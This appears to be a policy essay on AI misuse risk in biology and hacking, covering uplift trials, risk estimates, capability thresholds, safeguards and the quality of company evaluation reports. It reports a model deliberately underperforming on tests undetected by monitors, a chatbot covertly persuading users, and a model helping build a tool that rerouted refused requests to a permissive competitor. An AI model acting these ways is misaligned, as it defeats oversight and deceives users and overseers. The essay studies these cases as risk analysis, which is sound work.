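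Defenders gain some time if they get a strong model first, as they did through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. That lead may be short, because GPT-5.5 was only a few months behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

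*AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) describes a search of the software inside internet-connected devices, including some in critical infrastructure. Some equipment will stay vulnerable however quickly its makers find the flaws. An industrial controller, for example, can run for years without an update because its owner would have to shut down part of a plant to install one.

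## From capability to an estimate of risk

Officials can count hacking incidents, but biological attacks have been so rare that there is almost no data on them. Anyone estimating whether models make such an attack appreciably more likely therefore has to combine a few measurements with a lot of guesswork. The estimates differ enormously, mostly because of factors that no test of a model can measure.

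### Attempts, success and harm

The expected harm from one kind of attack over a given period is

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it does.

A model's marginal risk is the difference it makes to this total. The model could change any of the three terms by encouraging more people to try, helping them succeed, or helping them do more damage.

Take an example with invented base figures. Without models, people make 100 attempts over some period, each with a 0.1% chance of success, which gives 0.1 expected successes. Active Site's laboratory trial estimated that models multiplied beginners' success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If that multiplier applied to a whole attack, the expected number of successes would be:

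| | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Without models | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| With models, low end of the interval | 0.074 | 0.148 |
| With models, central estimate | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| With models, high end of the interval | 0.262 | 0.524 |

With 100 attempts, the marginal risk is 0.04 extra successes, with an interval from 0.026 fewer to 0.162 more. If each success killed 10,000 people, that would mean 400 extra expected deaths, with an interval from 260 fewer to 1,620 more.

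Doubling the number of attempts doubles every figure. It also raises expected successes more than the central estimate of uplift does, since 200 unaided attempts give 0.2 expected successes and 100 aided attempts give 0.14. If models led many more people to believe they could carry out an attack, the risk could rise a lot even if the models' advice was poor. A trial with recruited volunteers can't measure this effect on the number of attempts.

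Nobody knows the real base figures either. If the chance of success is actually 0.01% or 1%, every number in the table changes tenfold. This uncertainty is larger than the trial's, where the top of the interval is only about three and a half times the bottom.

### From one task to a whole attack

The multiplier of 1.4 comes from laboratory tasks, and an attack involves much more than laboratory work. An attacker would have to choose a pathogen that would spread, obtain materials without attracting attention, make the pathogen and release it. If the attack fails when any step fails, its chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step.

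If a model multiplied the chance of success at one step of an attack by 1.4, it would multiply the whole attack's chance of success by 1.4 too. If it did so at three steps, it would multiply the overall chance by about 2.7. Using the ends of the trial's interval at all three steps gives factors from 0.4 to 18. But a step that already works 90% of the time can improve by a factor of at most 1.11. The trial also left out some of the steps.

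Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to put figures on the whole chain. The study, from the research organisation GovAI, covers individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. It multiplies six estimates:

- how many people there are with a given level of training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
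- what share of those could get past the other obstacles, including the police
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti then estimates the risk if models passed two thresholds and nobody took countermeasures. Models would pass the first if a trial found that they enable an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. They would pass the second if a panel of experts judged that attack plans written with a model's help are satisfactory. The estimated chance of such an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, so the marginal risk would be 12,000 deaths a year.

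Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed the study and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. This is fairly close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers used Righetti's model, so their estimates could share its mistakes. Righetti's 90% range for the second scenario runs from 0.15% to 13%.

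These figures describe what might follow from an ability that nobody has demonstrated, so the 1.0% is not an estimate of the risk from the models people use today.

### What forecasters expected from the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute approached the problem from the other end, by asking people how much a laboratory result should change their view of the risk. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before anyone knew the results of the Active Site trial, the respondents predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. These were the median predictions:

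| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. Every group expected models to help, and the virologists' predictions were the least accurate, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is to learn. But the groups were so small that the differences between them could be due to chance.

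The respondents also estimated the chance that human action would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. A quarter of the respondents said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, so even the middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most of them had been badly wrong about the trial, yet their estimates of outbreak risk changed little. That is reasonable if beginners' laboratory skill was only a small part of their concern. For example, the survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents.

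Parry and colleagues then described an imaginary repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of the people with models succeeded and 5% of the people without. Given this fivefold uplift, the respondents' median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. One simple way to get 0.7% is to suppose that a third of the original risk comes from people whose chance of success would rise fivefold, and the rest from accidents, states and skilled groups that the uplift wouldn't affect. The total is then 0.1% × 5 + 0.2%. The same assumption gives 1.2% for a tenfold uplift, close to the respondents' median of 1.3% when they imagined that half of the participants had succeeded.

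Respondents didn't expect anything like that soon. Their median forecast for the group with models was 7% if the study were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. This time their forecasts may be too low, because models' scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters predicted.

Risk estimates depend heavily on the evidence people are asked to imagine. In an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity also put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. Their median rose to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Respondents to the later survey raised their estimate by less when asked to imagine a quarter of beginners completing the laboratory work. The trial suggests that high test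 scores translate poorly into practical help, so 1.5% is probably too high as a response to scores alone.

### Persuasion in tests and in ordinary use

For persuasion, by contrast, researchers have measured both what models can do in a test and what happens when people use them normally. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group had a version that quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted the conversation. The others had an ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

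Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader scale of attitudes, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the covert argument and 0.36 for the open conversation, about ten times as large.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely brought up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never saw the topic mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But the covert arguments reached about half of the group. If they had moved those people as much as the open conversation did, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, five times what Velez and colleagues found. So rarity halved the effect, and the weakness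 of the covert arguments reduced it by a further factor of five. The covert remarks had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. A chatbot that argued harder would be easier to detect, and people in the covert group already rated theirs as more biased and were less keen to keep using it.

A test of persuasion alone would have greatly overstated how much this chatbot changed people's opinions. The study may itself overstate the effect of covert persuasion, because the researchers chose an issue on which few people have firm views. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive.

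There is little reason to expect the same shrinkage in biology. Someone who wants help with a weapon starts the conversation and keeps asking, so the effect doesn't depend on the model getting a chance to engage them. A small average effect is also less reassuring than it is for elections. Swinging an election usually means moving many people a little, but a single success could start an epidemic even if models were useless to almost everyone who tried.

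### The five biology cases

Some evidence about real use in biology appeared in September 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons:

- **Chikungunya.** A filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered this mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more harmful, at a military research institute.
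- **Bird flu.** A researcher spent weeks and thousands of messages on plans to study how the virus adapts to mammals.
- **Poxviruses.** Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The project concerned genes that help this family of viruses, which includes smallpox, to evade the immune system.
- **Venoms.** A researcher with state support built a catalogue of venom components and a system for optimising them. The stated aim was new medicines, but some of the components can paralyse.
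- **Toxins.** A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

All five users got round Anthropic's ban on access from certain countries. None of them used the company's strongest models.

The cases are good evidence that working scientists, some of them in state programmes, want these models enough to evade controls. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, which almost nobody outside the company could have seen. It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

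They don't show that anyone was building a weapon, and Anthropic doesn't say anyone was. It calls them "evidence not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" but of states evading its controls to do research that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar whom Gounder (2026) quotes in *Anthropic report*, pointed out that the pathogens already circulate in parts of the world, so there are ordinary reasons to study them. American military laboratories study infectious diseases too. Hiding from Anthropic could suggest a secret programme, but scientists might equally hide because their country is blocked and they want the best tools. To tell the difference, Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding and other evidence that the country has a weapons programme.

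The cases can't show how much Claude helped either, because nobody knows how the same scientists would have done without it. Anthropic judged that Claude's help with the bird flu work was limited and mostly clerical. Writing a grant application in an hour saves a scientist days of tedious work, but that is very different from making a virus more dangerous. The five cases also don't give a rate of misuse, because Anthropic picked them for being notable and may have missed the most careful users. They show that capable people are interested, but they don't provide the number of attempts that the formula needs.

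### Beginners or trained people

Much of the research on uplift has focused on beginners, usually on the grounds that they are numerous and have the most to learn. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who said AI's main threat was that it lowers the barrier for less skilled people and states. Seventy per cent thought that AI already raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two or three years. These answers concern the direction of the risk, so they are little help in estimating its size.

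Others think trained people matter more than beginners. Trained people know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a better model sooner. If so, a trial of beginners would reveal the risk too late. The main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was an American biodefence researcher, which gives this view some support. The best reply is that trained people gain less because they already know much of what a model could tell them, and that very few of them want to kill anyone.

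Righetti's rounded figures show how both sides could be right, at different times. Multiplying the number of people, the share who could make a virus and the share who would try gives the expected number of attempts a year by capable people, before allowing for any that the authorities stop:

| | Number of people | Capable attempts a year, before | Capable attempts a year, if models pass both thresholds |
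|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory doctorates | 150,000 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Other science graduates | 20 million | 0.006 | 0.132 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.002 | 0.040 |

The small group of specialists accounts for about half of the attempts before models pass the thresholds and about a tenth afterwards, although its own number of attempts doubles. On these assumptions, trained people are the bigger worry now, but less trained people would be the bigger worry if models became good at coaching them. Because the table leaves out states and large organisations, Righetti suggests treating the totals as a lower bound on the biological risk from such models.

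Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of uplift among trained biologists. It would be harder to run than a trial of beginners, because two experts can differ far more than two novices. One solution would be to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and compare the two results.

### Knowledge, materials and intent

Models mostly supply knowledge. If would-be attackers mainly lack materials or a reason to attack, better advice won't change much.

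According to Righetti, the most common explanation for why terrorists haven't caused an epidemic is that doing so is technically difficult, which also discourages people from trying. Experts interviewed for the study didn't think any one obstacle would stop every attempt. Several compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, where an attack has to pass through a hole in every slice. On this view, a model adds most to the danger if it makes several obstacles easier to overcome at once.

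Sceptics reply that this is plausible but mostly untested. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that policy should focus on specific stages of the chain instead of all general-purpose models. It called for more precise accounts of how models would raise the risk of physical harm, and for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions. The Active Site trial has since tested the laboratory stage in this way, and its result was closer to what sceptics expected than to what most forecasters predicted. No comparable experiment has yet been done for the other stages.

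Intent is the hardest part of the estimate to measure. Righetti assumes that if models made the work easier, the share of science graduates who try in a given year would double from 0.03 to 0.06 per million, and that the share of people without a science degree who try would also double. Without this doubling, the expected attempts in the last column of the table would add up to about 0.10 a year instead of 0.19, so nearly half of the total comes from a guess about motivation. The guess may be sensible, since people seldom attempt what they think is impossible, but no test of a model could confirm it.

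Materials are less of an obstacle for some people than for others. Anthropic thought the bird flu researcher's group probably already had samples of the virus. A model can't give samples to a beginner at home, although it might offer advice on obtaining materials.

### Safeguards and the open-weight lag

Anthropic argues that its filters work well on the subjects they cover. The filters blocked the chikungunya request, and the bird flu researcher could use only the company's weakest models. The poxvirus, venom and toxin projects went ahead largely because the filters aren't meant to stop that kind of work, which could equally lead to a medicine. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

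The best counter-argument is that a safeguard on one model removes only the advantage that model has over the best one the user can still reach. The chikungunya request had come through a platform that resold access to models. After the block, the platform's developers added a feature that sent anything Claude would refuse to a more permissive competitor. Claude wrote much of the code, because the developers described the job as fixing excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

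Open-weight models limit that difference, because their makers can't withdraw them or stop people from removing their safeguards. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed models on 3 December 2026. The American model Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI put the average lag in early 2026 at four months.

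The gap may be wider for abilities that developers can't practise for. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks at an earlier date and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests, but by eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide to how models handle unfamiliar problems. None of these estimates is specific to biology.

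Laboratories could shorten the lag by training their models on another model's answers. This can reproduce some of that model's abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently. In 2026 Anthropic disrupted covert campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories to do this with Claude. If a laboratory published the weights of a model trained this way, people could use the copied abilities without Claude's safeguards.

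By any of these estimates, people can now download models at least as capable overall as those in the mid-2025 trial. Safeguards on closed models mainly restrict access to capabilities that models have gained in the past three to ten months.

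## Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out

A developer has to choose a model's safeguards before anyone knows how much the model would help an attacker. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each applied stronger protections to a model because their tests could no longer rule out that it was dangerous, although neither company had shown that it was. In 2026, OpenAI went further and concluded that its newest model had a severe hacking capability.

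### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI published its first thresholds in December 2023, in a policy called the Preparedness Framework, well before any model came near them. Its two levels are "High" and "Critical", and each field has its own definitions. OpenAI used these for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (slightly shortened here):

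- High in biology and chemistry: the model can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats.
- Critical in biology and chemistry: the model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.
- Critical in cybersecurity: the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

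OpenAI can still release a model rated High or Critical. It must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development, because a model that good at hacking could do damage from inside the company.

Anthropic's version in 2025 was a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. It required filters to block such help and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. By 2026, Anthropic had separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and new ones (CB-2), according to the news site gentic.news. These roughly match OpenAI's High and Critical levels in biology.

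Tests can't measure "meaningful help" directly, so OpenAI uses scores as a proxy. It assumes that novices mainly lack laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and compares the model with experts on four tests of these abilities. The threshold on three of the tests is the experts' 80th percentile. On the fourth, it is a consensus score of 80%, based on the experts' most common answer to each question. If the assumption is wrong, a model could exceed all four thresholds without making anyone more dangerous.

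### Why beating the experts settled so little

A company testing a model against a threshold can conclude that the model has the capability, that the model lacks it, or that the evidence doesn't rule it out. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra, fell short of the Critical threshold for hacking. Those models could find flaws and build parts of exploits, but they couldn't carry out complete attacks by themselves, so OpenAI rated them High.

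In biology, it used to be easy to conclude that a model lacked a dangerous capability. A model that knew less about laboratory work than an ordinary virologist was unlikely to coach a beginner through a difficult project. That argument stopped working once models overtook the experts, but no similar argument shows that they can coach a beginner. Expert knowledge is probably necessary for this, though the laboratory trial suggests that it isn't sufficient.

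Testers can learn much more from such a test when the model loses than when it wins. Suppose, using invented figures, that they start with a 30% chance that a model is dangerous in this sense. A dangerous model would beat the experts 95% of the time, and a harmless one would still beat them 80% of the time, because answering questions is so much easier than guiding someone's work. The chance that the model is dangerous then falls to about 10% if it loses to the experts, but rises only to about 34% if it wins.

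A company that cannot rule out a danger has to decide how to treat the uncertainty. If its policy requires safeguards only when the evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold, any gap in the evidence favours treating the model as below it. Gentic.news calls this a structural bias and suggests intermediate warning levels that would lead companies to treat uncertain cases more cautiously. In practice, companies have often acted before they had evidence that a model had crossed a threshold.

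### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which it had not used before. It said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for these protections, although it had ruled this out for earlier models. It did not say that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Part of the evidence was a small trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, didn't need the protections.

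OpenAI was close to a similar decision. In June, it warned that its models would soon be capable of "novice uplift" without further safeguards, according to Fortune (2025). Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems work, said the company worried less about entirely new threats than about people copying ones that experts already knew well.

The following month, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence. The agent belonged to the same family as o3, which had outscored most virologists. OpenAI had already described o3 as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

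Both decisions look less urgent in hindsight, because participants who used o3 and Opus 4 in that summer's laboratory trial were no more likely to finish the work than those who didn't. But the companies had to choose before those results were available, and the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate, so the precautions may still have been reasonable even if the danger turns out to be small.

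The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a broader judgement on the same period. The countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the series. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated advisers, but Bengio and colleagues had full control over the content. They concluded that how much AI adds to biological and chemical risk remains substantially uncertain. They took seriously that developers could not rule out their models helping novices, but did not treat this as proof that the models were doing so. They published the report in February 2026, before the leading models became much better at hacking.

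### The GPT-6 decisions

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical hacking capability in its model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later.

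The most important new evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard tools, but no hints. These were the main results:

- After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours.
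- Astra took less than 12 hours to find and exploit an unknown flaw in a hardened operating system, which let it turn an ordinary user's access into full control.
- On 226 challenges from Irregular involving real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven hardest.

This was a claim about what the model had done, not a precaution. You could still question whether the model strictly meets the definition, which requires "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's detailed examples are one browser and one operating system, and Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. The definition's other condition, that the model carry out a new attack when given only a broad goal, has looked easier to satisfy since Astra took over AISI's simulated network. Either way, the evidence is much more direct than any available in biology, where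 nobody can safely let a model try the whole task.

OpenAI's biology rating for Astra was still precautionary. Astra passed three of the four tests for a High rating once OpenAI counted refusals as successes. But two of those three may be saturated, and without them Astra would have passed one of the remaining two. OpenAI wrote that laboratory studies might eventually change its conclusion.

OpenAI assessed Critical biological capability using the four prediction tests described earlier. The table gives the best score OpenAI reported for any version of Astra.

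| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants of a gene-therapy virus | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Changes to the protein SHP2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Viruses and their hosts | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus (lower is better) | | 12.58 | 9.40 |

OpenAI concluded that Astra didn't need to be treated as Critical in biology. It was well short of three of the thresholds and fairly close to the one for the gene-therapy virus, where it did no better than its predecessor.

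In November, OpenAI reached the same conclusion about GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology. According to Mowshowitz, scores had fallen slightly on the tests for High and risen slightly on the tests for Critical. The pandemic experts Turner quotes had found the model weak at inventing new threats. SecureBio independently found "mixed changes" and no distinct step up. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points above Astra, but did worse than earlier models on molecular biology and on highly specialised questions.

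The best available evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that GPT-6.2 Astra is below Critical in biology. Mowshowitz doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating, but he isn't sure. One of his worries is that a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. When researchers set GPT-6 Astra up to try this, OpenAI found that the model could do it without its monitors detecting it. This makes a low score less reassuring, though it isn't evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra deliberately did badly on its tests.

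### The precautionary argument

The case for acting on a "not ruled out" verdict has three premises:

1. The possible harm is so severe that even weak evidence is a good reason to act.
2. Safeguards cost little compared with that harm.
3. If the safeguards turn out to be unnecessary, the company can remove them.

A company that accepts all three should add safeguards now and keep testing. In numbers, safeguards are worth having when

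*q* × *r* × *L* > *C*,

where *q* is the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, *L* is the extra harm it would then cause each year without safeguards, *r* is the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and *C* is what they cost each year.

One possible value for *L*, from Righetti's study, is 12,000 expected deaths a year if models became good enough to coach many more people. Suppose a model has only a 5% chance of being that good, and safeguards would prevent half of the harm. The safeguards would then save 300 lives a year in expectation. If society is willing to spend $10 million to prevent a death, they would be worth up to $3 billion a year. Weak evidence can therefore justify a lot of spending, as stated in the first premise.

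A common objection is that this reasoning would also justify restricting textbooks, search engines or university courses, because anyone can imagine a harm large enough to outweigh a tiny probability. I think the reasonable reply is that the probability must be based on some evidence.

For language models, the concern is based on tests in which the models outscored specialists and helped untrained people write workable plans, but the 5% figure is still a guess.

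The value of *r* matters just as much. If an attacker can get nearly the same help from an open-weight model, safeguards on a closed one might prevent only 5% of the harm. In this example, the expected number of lives saved would then drop from 300 to 30. Safeguards can also cause severe harm. Heidecke's colleagues at OpenAI have to consider that the abilities that might help someone make a weapon could also help someone find a cure.

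### What safeguards cost

The claim that safeguards have little downside is harder to accept when you count the legitimate users they block. Almost everyone who asks a model about viruses has a legitimate reason, so even an accurate filter mostly blocks the wrong people. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations about biology are with someone who means harm. A filter that blocks 95% of those and 1% of the others would stop 95 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones, so more than 99% of the blocked conversations would be innocent.

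Turner's trouble getting AI agents to check facts in a biosecurity review is a mild example. A blocked researcher may lose an afternoon or switch to a model with weaker safeguards. In cybersecurity, a false alarm can also directly reduce safety by stopping a defender from finding a flaw before an attacker does. OpenAI admitted that Astra's safeguards would at first cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and warned that they might pause legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking.

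The usual remedy is to give vetted users more access. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities, and planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This helps people at well-known institutions, but probably does less for a student or an independent researcher. It also creates a new weakness. SecureBio notes that a company may switch off its filters for trusted users, leaving only the model's own refusals.

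Safeguards also burden the developer. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting the main one on 28 August. These delays were short, and a company facing strong competitors might not accept much longer ones.

Safeguards may still be worth their drawbacks, but a company has to take those drawbacks into account. A narrow filter is therefore easier to justify on weak evidence than a ban on a whole subject.

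### Whether a decision can be reversed

A company that runs a model on its own computers can change the model's filters at any time. The company can loosen them if a trial finds no danger, or tighten them if it finds more danger than expected. METR relies on this in arguing that companies needn't finish a long trial before every release. A few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can still respond.

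The argument fails for open-weight models because developers can't withdraw them after release. Releasing a dangerous model would be a permanent mistake, while a developer that waits can still publish the weights later. The case for caution is therefore stronger for open-weight releases than for any other kind. It is also harder to act on, because a filter on the developer's own service would not be enough, and the main alternative is to withhold the model.

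Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to deal with this by training a version of the larger model to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. It concluded that even this version fell short of its High threshold. The test is sensible for a release that nobody can take back, but the weights will still be available in later years, when attackers will have better methods. Theft of the weights has the same effect as an open release, which is why the ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 covered security as well as filters.

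A company may keep safeguards even when it could remove them. In September 2026, 14 months after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still treating its models as High in biology as a precaution, despite the disappointing results of the laboratory trial. It had good reason to, because the models had improved in the meantime. But if models always improve before a trial is finished, no trial will ever be recent enough to justify loosening safeguards.

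### Whether company reports support their conclusions

Outsiders can judge these decisions only if companies explain them. Stein-Perlman (2025), who follows AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* that companies usually didn't explain them. Stein-Perlman objected less to the results than to the companies' failure to show how the results supported their conclusions.

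In its report on o3, OpenAI concluded that the model was only on the cusp of High, even though it matched or beat the experts on most of the biology tests. OpenAI didn't explain why those scores weren't enough, or what scores would have been. Google reported results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro but didn't compare the model with people. Anthropic said that Sonnet 4 was below its threshold of concern and repeatedly pointed out that it was weaker than Opus 4, but Sonnet 4 could be weaker and still be dangerous.

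Stein-Perlman also argued that companies got less out of their models than a determined user would. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The score of Google's model on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when Google allowed it several attempts. Stein-Perlman still thought Meta's model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests hadn't shown that.

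None of the companies appears to have replied directly. One reader defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that the tests don't require a model to remember things over long periods or learn on the job, so even impressive scores may mean little in practice. The laboratory trial later gave this defence some support. OpenAI may well have been right about o3, but readers couldn't verify that from its report.

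OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra is better in this respect. It gives a threshold for each test, explains where most of them came from, and describes a kind of evidence that could change the conclusion. It still doesn't explain why passing three of the four tests is enough for a High rating, or whether two would have been. OpenAI also decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough for release, and has a strong commercial interest in the answer.

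### What METR learned from the laboratory trial

Better evidence would make these decisions easier. A co-author's account published by METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million. The Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. Unlike a trial, a set of questions can easily be reused on each new model. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because models now overtake the experts within months, after which the questions can no longer rule out a danger.

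Finding skilled people for the trial was harder than finding money. Four people spent more than a year designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. METR therefore recommends permanent teams that can repeat the work, funded either jointly by AI companies or by government institutes.

Time was the other problem. The laboratory work in the Active Site trial alone took eight weeks, while companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out during the trial. The schedule was still tight for SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio received the model on 26 October, reported its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

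METR proposes running trials about every six months, separately from any release, with several models in each. Developers would still use quick tests for each new model, and the trials would show how much a model with a given score on those tests helps real beginners. If each trial cost as much as the original, two a year would cost less than $4 million.

The account suggests that a 15-percentage-point advantage for people using models would help clarify what to do. A trial the size of the first could reliably detect a difference that large, but not one of five points. Trials may also underestimate the danger, because participants need time to learn how to use new models and outsiders need time to build tools around them. The first trial covered only beginners doing known laboratory work, whereas the Critical threshold concerns whether models help teams of experts design something new. Testing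 that would be much harder, and METR wants researchers to start piloting such studies now.

METR also advises companies to build their safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Good filters take months to develop, and early use lets a company find and reduce the false alarms that hinder scientists. A company that waited for a clear result would have to choose between delaying its next model and releasing it with untried filters.
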